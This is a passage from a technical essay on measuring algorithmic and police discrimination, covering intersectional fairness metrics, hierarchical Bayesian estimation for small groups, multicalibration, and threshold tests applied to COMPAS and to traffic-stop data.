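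e^(−ε) ≤ P(decision = d | A = a) / P(decision = d | A = b) ≤ e^ε.

For a given decision, the smallest ε that works is the logarithm of the highest group rate minus the logarithm of the lowest. The overall ε is the largest of these values across all decisions. It is zero exactly when the decision is independent of the attributes. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, but it considers only the favourable decision.

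In ProPublica's data, 58.8 per cent of Black and 34.8 per cent of white defendants have higher-risk scores. The ratio is 1.69, and its logarithm is 0.52. For low-risk scores, the ratio is 1.58 and the logarithm is 0.46. The larger logarithm, 0.52, is ε for these two groups.

Subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues proposed, uses differences instead of ratios and weights each one by the size of the group. A decision is γ-subgroup fair if, for every group a,

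P(A = a) × |P(decision = 1) − P(decision = 1 | A = a)| ≤ γ.

Across all defendants, 46.0 per cent have higher-risk scores. Black defendants make up 51 per cent of the data, and their rate is 12.8 percentage points above the overall rate. Multiplying their share of the data by this difference gives 0.066. The same calculation gives 0.038 for white defendants. If all 20 people in a small group had higher-risk scores, their rate would be 54 points above the overall rate, but the result would be only 0.0015.

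The weighting makes γ much easier to estimate, since a large gap in a tiny group may well be chance. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d groups, but the sample needed to estimate all their weighted gaps to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to d. (Finding the worst group among them is still computationally hard.)

Foulds and colleagues object that the weighting gives minorities the least protection. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of a minority. γ is 0.175 if the minority is half the population and 0.014 if it is 2 per cent, while ε is log 8, or about 2.1, in both cases. The objection is reasonable against γ as a definition of fairness, but ε depends entirely on the most extreme groups, which often have the least data.

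Limiting ε for the smallest groups also limits it for the larger groups they make up. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it must lie between the highest and the lowest of them. In an invented example of university admissions, ε is 1.51 for race and gender together, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. The 1.51 comes from the rejection rates, which are 31 per cent for one group and 7 per cent for another. The ratio of their admission rates, 69 and 93 per cent, is much closer to 1.

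*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* also claims that if ε stays within some limit in every department, it stays within that limit for the university as a whole. Bickel and colleagues' invented university is a counterexample. Its two departments, machismatics and social warfare, each admit men and women at the same rate, so ε is zero in both. But the university as a whole admits 45 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, which gives an ε of 0.17. The claim holds if men and women apply to the departments in the same proportions.

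### Zero counts and Dirichlet smoothing

A raw estimate of ε becomes infinite if any one group has a count of zero. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 300 of 1,000 people in one group and for none of the five people in another. The second group's rate is zero, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is infinite. Yet if the true rate in the small group were also 30 per cent, there would be a 17 per cent chance that the model predicted a high income for none of its five members.

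The usual remedy is Dirichlet smoothing. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior for a set of probabilities that add up to one, and using it here amounts to adding α imaginary people for each possible decision. If N_d of a group's N members get decision d, and there are k possible decisions, the smoothed rate is

(N_d + α) / (N + kα).

With α = 1, the rate for the group of five becomes 1/7, or 14 per cent, and ε is 0.74. With α = 0.1, the rate is 1.9 per cent and ε is 2.75. Smoothing makes ε finite, but for a group this small, its value depends mostly on the analyst's choice of α.

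It also pulls every group's estimate towards an even split, regardless of the rates in other groups, as happened with Ferrara and colleagues' estimate for the two girls under 18.

### The hierarchical model, line by line

Foulds and colleagues' model instead pulls a small group towards the rate that its separate attributes would suggest. It works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value: 0 for a rate of 50 per cent, −1 for 27 per cent and −2 for 12 per cent. With some symbols changed to match earlier sections, the model is:

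1. c, βᵢ ~ N(m, s²)
2. τ ~ Exponential(λ)
3. ηⱼ ~ N(c + β·xⱼ, τ²)
4. pⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−ηⱼ))

The first line adds a constant c and a coefficient βᵢ for each attribute value to get a prediction. The analyst chooses m and s, which describe the plausible coefficients. In an invented example, c is −0.8, which corresponds to a 31 per cent chance of a high income. Being a woman subtracts 1.2, being from outside the United States subtracts 0.3, and belonging to a certain racial group subtracts 0.5. The prediction for someone with all three attributes is −2.8, or 5.7 per cent.

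In the second line, τ is how far groups typically depart from the additive prediction. The model estimates τ from all the groups together, using an exponential prior that makes small values more likely than large ones.

The third line gives each group j its own log-odds, ηⱼ. The list xⱼ records which attribute values the group has, so c + β·xⱼ is the additive prediction for ηⱼ, and ηⱼ can be higher or lower than that. The fourth line converts the log-odds into a rate.

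If τ were zero, every group would get its additive prediction, as in ordinary logistic regression. If τ were very large, every group would get roughly its raw rate. In between, the more data a group has, the further its estimate can move from the additive prediction towards its raw rate. With τ = 0.3, the pooling weight on a group's own data in the example is roughly 2 per cent for a group of five, 46 per cent for a group of 172 and 96 per cent for a group of 5,000. If none of the five foreign women has a high income, the model's estimate is about 5.6 per cent, compared with 0 for the raw rate and 14 per cent for smoothing with α = 1.

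Foulds and colleagues recommend fully Bayesian estimation, which averages the predicted rates over many plausible sets of parameter values instead of using only the most likely set.

### How well does it work?

Foulds and colleagues first tested how well the model predicts each group's rates in data it has not seen. They compared the model with raw rates, Dirichlet smoothing, ordinary logistic regression, a neural network and naive Bayes, which treats the attributes as unrelated among people with the same outcome. In each dataset, they predicted both what happened to people and what an algorithm decided about them. The algorithm was the score itself for COMPAS and a logistic regression for Adult. They then repeated everything with a tenth of the training data.

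The hierarchical model was the only one that beat both raw rates and smoothing in all eight comparisons, but it was never the best predictor. Neural networks were best at predicting what happened to people, and simpler models were best at predicting the algorithms' decisions. Bayesian logistic regression, which has no deviations for individual groups, beat the hierarchical model in seven comparisons but did worse than the raw rates in the eighth. This suggests that the attributes combined almost additively in these data, and that the deviations mainly protected against cases where an additive model predicts poorly.

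A second test used artificial outcomes so that the true disparities were known. Foulds and colleagues kept the real group sizes but drew each person's risk from a normal distribution that depended on the group, then applied a cut-off. Raw estimates of ε and γ ranged from close to the true values to far from them. The hierarchical model and an average of all the models came closest overall. Smoothing gave accurate point estimates, but on the artificial Adult data its posterior distribution for ε missed the true value.

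For the third test, Foulds, Islam and colleagues estimated ε from only 1 per cent of each dataset, fewer than 500 people for Adult and about 70 for COMPAS. They reran the experiments, partly with finer racial categories, before publishing *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* in 2020, and many of the results changed. The table shows the average error in ε in both versions.

| Method | Adult, first version | Adult, published | COMPAS, first version | COMPAS, published |
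|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.105 | 2.295 | 0.541 | 1.524 |
| Dirichlet smoothing | 0.740 | 0.0934 | 0.485 | 0.923 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.089 | 0.393 | 0.153 |

An error of 2.105 means that the estimated ratio between the most extreme groups is wrong by a factor of about eight, and an error of 0.341 means a factor of 1.4. In the first version, Bayesian logistic regression clearly beat the hierarchical model on COMPAS. With about 70 people there is hardly any evidence for deviations, so the hierarchical model may mostly have added noise by allowing them. In the published version, the hierarchical model is slightly ahead. The 0.0934 for smoothing may be a misprint for 0.934. If 0.0934 is correct, smoothing did almost as well on Adult as the far more elaborate model.

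This test used the median of all the models' estimates from full-size samples as the "truth." The errors therefore measure how quickly a method's estimates converge to that median, which could itself be wrong.

The prediction results in the published version are also more favourable to the hierarchical model, which came first in about 80 per cent of the comparisons. But the gain over smoothing can be small. With the 157 groups defined using every nationality, raw rates were off by 24 percentage points on average when predicting people's actual incomes. Smoothing reduced this to 12.2 points and the hierarchical model to 11.9. The hierarchical model helped more for the algorithm's decisions, reducing the error from 13.0 points with smoothing to 10.8. None of the methods could get close to zero error, because the test data rates they were compared with were themselves noisy.

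Both versions provide strong evidence that pooling works better than using raw rates. The evidence that this model works better than simpler Bayesian ones is weaker, because the ranking changed when the same researchers repeated the work.

They also used the model to ask whether COMPAS magnifies existing differences, by subtracting the ε for actual reoffending from the ε for the scores. The increase was about 0.5, with the middle half of the posterior running from 0.35 to 0.65. For Black and white defendants alone, the raw figures give 0.52 − 0.27, or about 0.26. Foulds and colleagues call their result strong evidence that COMPAS increases bias, but a cut-off can increase ε even when the score is perfectly accurate. If everyone in one group had a 60 per cent risk and everyone in another had 40 per cent, a cut-off of 50 per cent would label the whole first group higher risk and nobody in the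 second. The increase shows that the labels differ more between groups than reoffending does, but the cause could be the score, the cut-off or both.

### Two different estimates of ε

A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of group rates. To get a single ε from them, an analyst can either average each group's rate over all the sets and then calculate ε, or calculate ε for every set and take the median. Foulds and colleagues found that the two results often differed substantially.

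Suppose there are three groups, and each group's rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, independently of the others. Every group's average rate is 20 per cent, so the first method gives an ε of zero. But the three rates are equal in only a quarter of the possible combinations. In the rest, the highest rate is 30 per cent and the lowest is 10 per cent, so ε is log 3, or about 1.1. The median ε is therefore also about 1.1.

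The median is higher because random variation widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates in each set, just as it widens Lum and colleagues' gaps between the best and worst groups. Averaging the rates first removes most of this variation, but it can also make ε too small, since pooled estimates vary less than the true rates.

If the posterior is right, the median is a reasonable estimate of ε, and the three groups probably do differ. But a posterior for tiny groups depends heavily on the prior. Dirichlet smoothing treats the groups' rates as unrelated, so with a dozen small groups, nearly every set of rates drawn from the posterior will contain a very low one, even if the true rates are equal. On the artificial data, the median was sometimes far from the true ε, and the estimate from averaged rates was more accurate. An auditor who publishes that estimate should also show the spread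 of ε across the sets, because the estimate can be near zero even when there is a good chance of a large disparity.

### What the additive starting point assumes

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in the 1980s for the idea that racism and sexism together harm Black women by "more than the sum of the parts", as Foulds and colleagues put it. Their model assumes by default that the harm is exactly the sum of the parts, in log-odds, and departs from this only when a group has enough data to contradict it.

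The assumption has little effect on estimates for large groups. In Kearns and colleagues' example, the additive prediction is 50 per cent for all four combinations of race and sex, but with thousands of people in each, the deviations would recover the true rates of 0 and 100 per cent. Estimates for small groups can change a great deal. If the additive prediction is that 40 per cent of a group have higher-risk scores, but eight of its ten members do, the model's estimate with τ = 0.3 is about 47 per cent. With 800 of 1,000 members, it would be 78 per cent.

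The estimate also depends on τ. If τ were 1, eight out of ten would give an estimate of about 68 per cent. But the larger groups mainly determine τ. If attributes combine additively in most of them, τ will be small, and the model will largely hide a special harm to one small group. This is the same masking problem as in the business schools, but here there is a well-known theory that such harms exist. An analyst who expects a particular combination to matter can give it a separate coefficient. With a coefficient for Black women, for example, data on Black women of one nationality would inform the estimates for Black women of other nationalities.

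"The sum of the parts" also depends on the scale. Suppose the approval rate is 50 per cent for people with neither of two disadvantages, and each disadvantage halves the odds. The rate is then 33 per cent for people with one and 20 per cent for people with both. In log-odds, the effects add up exactly. In percentage points, each disadvantage alone lowers the rate by about 17, but the two together lower it by 30, which is less than the sum. A deviation of zero in the model therefore doesn't show whether two harms compound each other in the ordinary sense.

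### Multicalibration

A developer can correct a predictor one group at a time instead of estimating how it treats small groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. For example, about 30 per cent of Black women with a score of 0.3 should have the outcome, and the same should hold for women under 25, Black people under 25 and every other group in the collection. Multicalibration is a form of sufficiency, whereas ε and γ as defined above measure violations of independence.

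A typical algorithm searches for a group and score where the predictions are off, then corrects them. Suppose the people in one group who score 0.3 have the outcome 40 per cent of the time. The algorithm raises their scores by 0.1. This may worsen the calibration of another group that includes some of the same people, so the algorithm has to search again.

The process ends because each correction makes the predictions more accurate. If a group's outcomes are on average d higher than predicted, adding d to its members' scores reduces their mean squared error by d². If the group makes up a share s of the data, the overall error falls by sd². With s = 0.05 and d = 0.1, that reduction is 0.0005. A predictor that starts by giving everyone 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so it needs at most 500 such corrections.

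The argument works only if s is not too small, so the guarantee in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* covers collections of large groups. O'Neill and Costello point out that estimates for small groups are noisy, so corrections based on them can end up fitting the scores to chance variation. A group of five still benefits indirectly from corrections to the larger groups it belongs to, but there is no guarantee that its own scores are right. The hierarchical model at least gives an estimate for such a group, with a measure of its uncertainty.

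### Recent alternatives

Some newer methods exclude small groups from the fairness requirement. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) trains models to treat alike only large intersections, such as white women, and groups defined by a single attribute, such as all women. A developer can also add every combination of two attributes. Excluding small groups avoids fitting noise, but a group below the size limit is protected only through its separate attributes, which did not protect the Black women in the gerrymandering example.

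*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that comparing the groups with the highest and lowest rates requires a rate for every group, so the comparison works less well when data are sparse. The paper instead uses a distance called Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which is designed to need fewer samples.

O'Neill and Costello let the classifier decline to predict. Their method gives everyone with identical recorded characteristics the same yes-or-no prediction, and tests whether the predictions fit the evidence for every group and subgroup. Where neither answer fits, it abstains. In the COMPAS data, for example, it abstained for 126 non-white men who were aged 25 to 45, were charged with misdemeanour battery and had one to five prior offences. Of these men, 45 per cent reoffended, yet all three standard models in the comparison predicted that none would. Overall,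 the method abstained for 9.6 per cent of people in the COMPAS data and 50.4 per cent in the Adult data.

When the classifier made a prediction, it was right for 77.6 per cent of people in the COMPAS data, compared with 67 to 69 per cent for the other models. But O'Neill and Costello measured this on the same data they had used to build the classifier, so it may do worse on new defendants. It also abstains largely because it has to give a yes or no answer. A score of 0.45 would describe the 126 men well, and a judge could then decide what to do with people whose risk is close to 50 per cent.

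## Police searches in North Carolina and distributions nobody observes

Courts record COMPAS scores, so anyone with the data can compare them across groups. A police officer deciding whether to search a car also judges how likely the driver is to be carrying drugs, weapons or other contraband, but nobody writes that judgement down. The records show only whom the officer stopped, whom they searched and what they found.

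Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, built a hierarchical model to infer the unobserved distributions and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They define discrimination against a group as searching its members at a lower cut-off, meaning on weaker evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the same standard, a single cut-off for everyone, against parity constraints. Under this narrow definition, an officer who treats race itself as evidence of guilt, which American law mostly forbids, does not discriminate if the officer then applies one cut-off to everyone.

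### Comparing search rates

The simplest test, called the benchmark test, compares the share of stopped drivers whom officers search in each group. It checks the search decision for independence, or for conditional parity if the analyst conditions on permitted variables. Bickel and colleagues could condition on department because Berkeley recorded it, but police records mostly leave out the nervousness and evasive answers that officers also react to. If evasiveness indicates contraband and is more common in one group, search rates will differ even if officers apply the same cut-off to everyone.

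Testing for bias in stops is harder still, because the analyst has to decide whom the police could have stopped. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007), in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's “Stop-and-Frisk” Policy*, studied 125,000 stops of pedestrians in 1998 and early 1999. They used each group's arrests in the previous year as a stand-in for its crime rate, and modelled the number of stops of group a in precinct j as

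stops ~ Poisson(arrests × exp(μ + αₐ + βⱼ + εₐⱼ)),

with arrests scaled up to the 15 months of the study. The group effects αₐ are what they wanted to know. The precinct effects βⱼ and the leftover variation εₐⱼ come from normal distributions whose spread the model estimates, so this is an earlier hierarchical analysis of the same kind of question.

Relative to arrests, police stopped Black people 2.5 times and Hispanic people 1.9 times as often as white people on suspicion of violent crime. For weapons offences, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.6. The differences for property and drug crimes were smaller, and some were in the opposite direction. Conditioning on precinct widened the gap in stops, unlike at Berkeley, where conditioning on department removed the gap.

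Arrests are a questionable baseline, because if the police were already arresting Black people too readily, the baseline is too high and the model understates the disparity. Gelman and colleagues do not conclude that the police discriminated, since good policing may require questioning many people about a single crime.

### Comparing hit rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by looking at outcomes instead. If officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence than other drivers, those searches should find contraband less often. The hit-rate test, or outcome test, compares the share of searches that find contraband in each group. Researchers can use it without listing the officer's reasons, which has made it popular in studies of policing and lending.

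Comparing hit rates requires an outcome that the police don't control. In New York, about 1 in 8 stops of white people and 1 in 9.5 stops of Black people led to an arrest, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on less evidence. But officers also decide whom to arrest, so the difference could instead be due to their arresting white people too readily. Gelman and colleagues doubt this explanation but cannot rule it out, so they treat the hit rates only as supporting evidence. Whether officers find a gun or drugs is a better outcome because they have less control over it.

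A more basic problem is infra-marginality, which is also why a single cut-off for credit scores produces unequal error rates. The cut-off is the chance of finding contraband at which an officer only just decides to search, whereas the hit rate averages over everyone searched, including drivers far above the cut-off. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers can easily tell high-risk from low-risk drivers, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. Their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent of the time for Black drivers. The hit-rate test therefore indicates discrimination against Black drivers, although the officers applied the same cut-off to everyone.

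The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers at 10 per cent and Black drivers at 5 per cent. The white drivers they search all have a 50 per cent chance of carrying contraband. Half the Black drivers they search have a 92 per cent chance and half have an 8 per cent chance, so their average is also 50 per cent. The hit rates are equal, even though officers search Black drivers with an 8 per cent chance and would let white drivers with the same chance go.

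Using both tests together does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with the same search and hit rates but opposite discrimination:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers, situation 1 | Blue drivers, situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| Cut-off | 30% | 35% | 25% |

Officers search red drivers more often, and those searches succeed less often, so both tests point to discrimination against red drivers. That is correct in situation 1, but in situation 2 officers discriminate against blue drivers by applying the lower cut-off to them. Blue drivers' risks are more spread out in situation 2, so officers can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent. They can leave more low-risk blue drivers alone, and those they search are more often guilty.

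### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test estimates the cut-offs directly. For each group a in each police department j, it uses the number of stops n, searches S and hits H. It assumes that each stop works as follows:

1. The evidence in front of the officer implies a chance R that the driver has contraband. R varies between drivers and follows a beta distribution with mean mₐⱼ and concentration kₐⱼ.
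2. The officer searches the driver if R is at least the cut-off tₐⱼ.
3. A search finds contraband with probability R.

Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. A high concentration means that most drivers have a risk close to the group's mean, while a low one means that many are almost certainly innocent and a few are very likely guilty. Nervousness, evasiveness and anything else the officer saw affect the test only through R, so the analyst doesn't need a record of them.

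The process gives the probability of the counts:

Sₐⱼ ~ Binomial(nₐⱼ, P(R ≥ tₐⱼ)),

Hₐⱼ ~ Binomial(Sₐⱼ, E(R | R ≥ tₐⱼ)).

The expected search rate is the area under the risk curve above the cut-off, and the expected hit rate is the average risk in that area. If s and h stand for these two quantities, the likelihood is proportional to the product, over all groups and departments, of

s^S (1 − s)^(n − S) × h^H (1 − h)^(S − H).

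Two observed rates cannot determine three unknowns. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 800 rates and 1,200 unknowns. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that group and department contribute separately to the risk curve:

log-odds of mₐⱼ = uₐ + vⱼ, and log kₐⱼ = wₐ + xⱼ.

Foulds and colleagues start from a similar additive assumption, but their model lets each group depart from it. In the model used here, the risk curves must follow the assumption exactly, and only the cut-offs can vary freely. Setting v and x to zero for the largest department leaves 606 unknowns, 400 of which are cut-offs.

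The priors are

uₐ, wₐ ~ N(0, 2²),

vⱼ ~ N(μᵥ, σᵥ²), xⱼ ~ N(μₓ, σₓ²),

log-odds of tₐⱼ ~ N(μₐ, σₐ²).

The means μ also have N(0, 2²) priors, and each σ has the positive half of that distribution as its prior. These priors are loose, since two standard deviations either side of zero covers probabilities from 2 to 98 per cent.

The last prior matters most for departments that rarely search one group. The 100 departments stopped 67,508 Asian drivers in six years and searched 1.7 per cent of them, which averages about 11 searches and three hits per department. Three hits are too few to estimate a cut-off on their own. The model estimates the risk curve for Asian drivers in such a department from how Asian drivers differ from others across the state and how that department's drivers differ from those elsewhere. It then partially pools the department's cut-off for Asian drivers with those of other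 departments, as in the business school study.

### The estimated cut-offs

North Carolina supplied records of 9.5 million stops from 2009 to 2014. Simoiu and colleagues kept the 100 largest local departments and left out the state patrol, which made 47 per cent of the stops but only 12 per cent of the searches.

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cut-off | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
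| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Across the state, both older tests indicate discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but they give conflicting results for Asian drivers. They also often conflict within individual departments. Both indicate discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, and they conflict in 42. The threshold test estimates lower cut-offs for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department, and about the same cut-offs for Asian and white drivers.

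The gap appears in nearly every department, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The model pulls departments with few searches towards the state average for each group, so they will usually show the state's gap whatever their own officers do. The interval for Black drivers is also the widest of the four, even though they were searched more often than any other group. With nearly 100,000 searches, sampling error must be small, so most of this uncertainty is probably about the shape of the risk curve.

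The tests disagree in Raleigh, which has the state's second largest department in the data. Officers there searched 4 per cent of Black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 per cent of the searches of Black drivers and 13 per cent of those of white drivers. The hit-rate test therefore indicates discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test indicates discrimination against Black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them above a 6 per cent risk of carrying contraband, compared with 9 per cent for white drivers. The lower threshold is consistent with the higher hit rate because the test also estimates that the share of drivers with a risk above 20 per cent was four times as large among Black drivers. These few high-risk cases raise the hit rate for Black drivers even though officers also searched Black drivers on weaker evidence.

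Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test here. Two are that all three tests find discrimination against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh and that earlier research makes bias against white drivers unlikely. Neither is much evidence about the Black drivers' risk curve. The third reason is better because it uses information that was not included in the model. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52 per cent of the time. These drivers are the kind of high-risk group that the model inferred.

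### Checks on the model

The fitted model reproduces the observed search rates with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates with one of 2.9 points. A good fit is necessary, but it can't confirm the cut-offs, because both situations for the blue drivers would fit their data perfectly.

Officers don't all use the same cut-off, and they misjudge risks. Simoiu and colleagues simulated stops in which the cut-off varied randomly between stops, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. When they ran the test on the simulated data, the gap between groups persisted. Five points is a large variation, since lowering the cut-off for Black drivers by that much would more than triple their search rate. But the simulated risks came from the fitted model's own curves, so the simulation does not test whether those curves are right.

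They also ran placebo tests, replacing race with the day of the week and then with the season. The estimated cut-offs hardly changed, as expected if officers behave the same throughout the week and year. The method therefore doesn't produce false gaps between similar groups. It is more likely to err when the groups' risk curves have different shapes, but drivers stopped on different weekdays probably have similar curves.

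Officers might also lower their cut-off in circumstances that are more common for one group. If they search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at night, Black drivers will face a lower average cut-off without any double standard. Simoiu and colleagues fitted the model separately by year, time of day, age and sex, and found lower cut-offs for Black and Hispanic drivers in each analysis.

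They then counted only searches for which officers claimed probable cause, a stricter legal standard, and excluded those that a driver's probation might have prompted. The cut-offs became 40 per cent for white, 38 for Asian, 21 for Hispanic and 8 for Black drivers. The gaps kept the same direction but changed a great deal in size, so the individual percentages are less reliable than the ranking of white drivers above minority drivers.

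### New York and the national study

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) speeds up the original model by replacing its beta distributions with a family that is easier to compute. The new model assumes that signals from people with and without weapons follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and uses Bayes's rule to turn each signal into a chance of carrying a weapon. On 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2012, this cut the fitting time from nearly two hours to under a minute. The cut-offs for frisking were again lower for Black and Hispanic people, and had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the beta model.

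They also extended the test to the decision to stop someone, using about 723,000 stops for suspected possession of a weapon. Nobody records the people officers pass by, so they assumed that officers meet each group in proportion to its share of the precinct's residents. The estimated cut-offs were about 6 per cent for white, 2 per cent for Hispanic and 1 per cent for Black pedestrians. Halving or doubling the assumed share of white people barely changed these estimates, partly because the hit rates, which were much higher for white people, do not depend on that share.

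In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. The data from nine of these states, covering 470,000 searches, were detailed enough for the threshold test. Searches found contraband 28 per cent of the time for both white and Black drivers and 22 per cent of the time for Hispanic drivers, so the hit-rate test finds discrimination only against Hispanic drivers. The threshold test puts the cut-offs at 20 per cent for white, 16 for Black and 14 for Hispanic drivers, with intervals that do not overlap. As in Raleigh, the hit rates for white and Black drivers are equal in the model because a small number of Black drivers have a high risk of carrying contraband.

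Even with partial pooling, the national study needed a minimum amount of data, so it used only places with at least 1,000 stops and left out Vermont because officers there searched very few minority drivers in any county. The records of race were also unreliable. Texas officers had labelled only 37 per cent of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 79 per cent in Arizona, so Pierson and colleagues reclassified many of the Texas drivers by surname.

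Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana at the end of 2012, and searches then fell sharply for every group. Minority drivers still had lower estimated cut-offs than white drivers. The cut-offs also appeared to fall for all groups, though they should have risen if officers had become more selective. One explanation is that some officers kept searching people they suspected of having marijuana, which no longer counted as contraband. This would lower the estimates because a cut-off in this model is a chance of finding whatever the records count as a hit.

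### How much depends on the assumed curve

Suppose that officers search 5 per cent of a group and 30 per cent of the searches succeed. The cut-off can't be above 30 per cent, because every driver they search has at least that chance of carrying contraband. But these two rates set no useful lower limit. If 95 per cent of drivers have a 1 per cent chance of carrying contraband and the other 5 per cent have a 30 per cent chance, any cut-off between 1 and 30 per cent fits both rates exactly. Assuming smooth curves with additive effects narrows the range, so the estimate depends on those assumptions as well as on the counts.

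Goel, who helped to invent the test, later made the same criticism. Gaebler and Goel (2024) write in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the test's estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify them. The two families of curves agree closely in New York, but this is only partly reassuring, because the newer family can approximate many beta distributions and both models combine the effects of group and place in the same way. A family that allowed distinct types of people, as in the example with 1 and 75 per cent, would provide a stricter check.

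More worryingly, Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that the threshold test produced very different risk curves for the same groups when fitted separately to New York stops made in the light and in the dark. Officers have more trouble seeing a person's race after dark, so researchers compare stops at hours that are light for part of the year and dark for the rest, assuming that the people on the street are otherwise much the same. If that assumption is right, at least one set of curves is wrong, and the cut-offs that depend on them are doubtful too.

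Yuan and Ye instead fit one risk curve per group for both daylight and darkness, and require that the cut-off after dark be no higher than in daylight. In simulations, this version found more of the precincts with real bias, but its estimated cut-offs were further from the true ones than the standard test's. Yuan and Ye attribute the standard test's greater accuracy to overfitting, which is hard to accept because the estimates were compared with known true values. The new version also had an advantage, because the simulated data satisfied both of its assumptions.

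### A test without a curve

Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two older tests must be right if, as risk increases, the share of people at each level of risk who belong to a given group either never falls or never rises. One group is then higher-risk throughout, so at any shared cut-off it would have both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate.

If officers search Black drivers more often than white drivers and find contraband less often, could the cut-off for searching Black drivers still be the same or higher?

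- If Black drivers are the higher-risk group, their hit rate would be at least as high as white drivers' at a shared cut-off, and raising their cut-off could only increase it. But their hit rate is lower.
- If Black drivers are the lower-risk group, their search rate would be no higher than white drivers' at a shared cut-off, and raising their cut-off could only reduce it. But their search rate is higher.

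Both cases contradict the data, so the cut-off for Black drivers must be lower. This argument does not apply to the blue drivers in situation 2 because their risks are more spread out than the red drivers', which violates the condition. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on estimated risks in lending, law school, bail and police data, and found that it held approximately.

Applied to North Carolina's statewide rates, this test supports the finding of discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers without assuming a beta curve. It is inconclusive for Asian drivers, and for Black drivers in Raleigh. Gaebler and Goel used it on 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others.

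The test shows the direction of the gap but not its size, and it doesn't pool data between agencies. If two groups were identical and an agency treated them identically, chance would still produce a higher search rate and a lower hit rate for the minority about one time in four. Chance cannot explain the Californian results, because it would point to discrimination against white people just as often. But it does make the test a poor guide to a single small department, where the hierarchical model at least includes an estimate of uncertainty.

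### Several policies in one department

In both tests, a difference between places can look like a difference between races. Suppose that a department searches at a cut-off of 5 per cent in a heavily policed district and 15 per cent elsewhere, whatever the driver's race. If 80 per cent of the Black drivers it stops and 20 per cent of the white drivers are in the heavily policed district, the average cut-off is 7 per cent for Black drivers and 13 per cent for white drivers. This is nearly the gap that the threshold test found across North Carolina. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and note that a search may take fewer police resources where many officers are already on patrol. Their model allows cut-offs to differ between departments but not between districts of the same department.

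Analyzing smaller areas can help separate the effects of local policy from discrimination. In New York, *Precinct or Prejudice* found that Black and Hispanic people were disproportionately involved in stops with a low chance of success, partly because local policy concentrated stops in particular areas and partly because of discriminatory enforcement. But dividing North Carolina's departments into districts would leave fewer searches in each cell and make the estimates depend more on pooling.

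Differences in the suspected offence could skew the tests' results in a similar way. Officers may reasonably search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and North Carolina's data do not include the suspected crime. If officers suspected Black and Hispanic drivers of more serious crimes, with good reason, the lower cut-offs for those drivers would not show a double standard.

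All the tests of searches also take the stops as given. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), which studies police use of force, points out that if officers discriminate in whom they stop, some encounters never enter the records. Needless stops can make the searches look fairer. If officers stop 1,000 Black drivers and search 50, the search rate is 5 per cent. If they stop another 1,000 for no good reason and search none, it falls to 2.5 per cent.

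## Hospital readmission and a comparison of estimators

Estimates of how a predictor treats small groups are easier to check than the threshold test's cut-offs, which nobody can compare with the true values. A researcher can treat the rates in a very large dataset as the truth, draw a small sample from it, and see which method comes closest to those rates using the sample alone.

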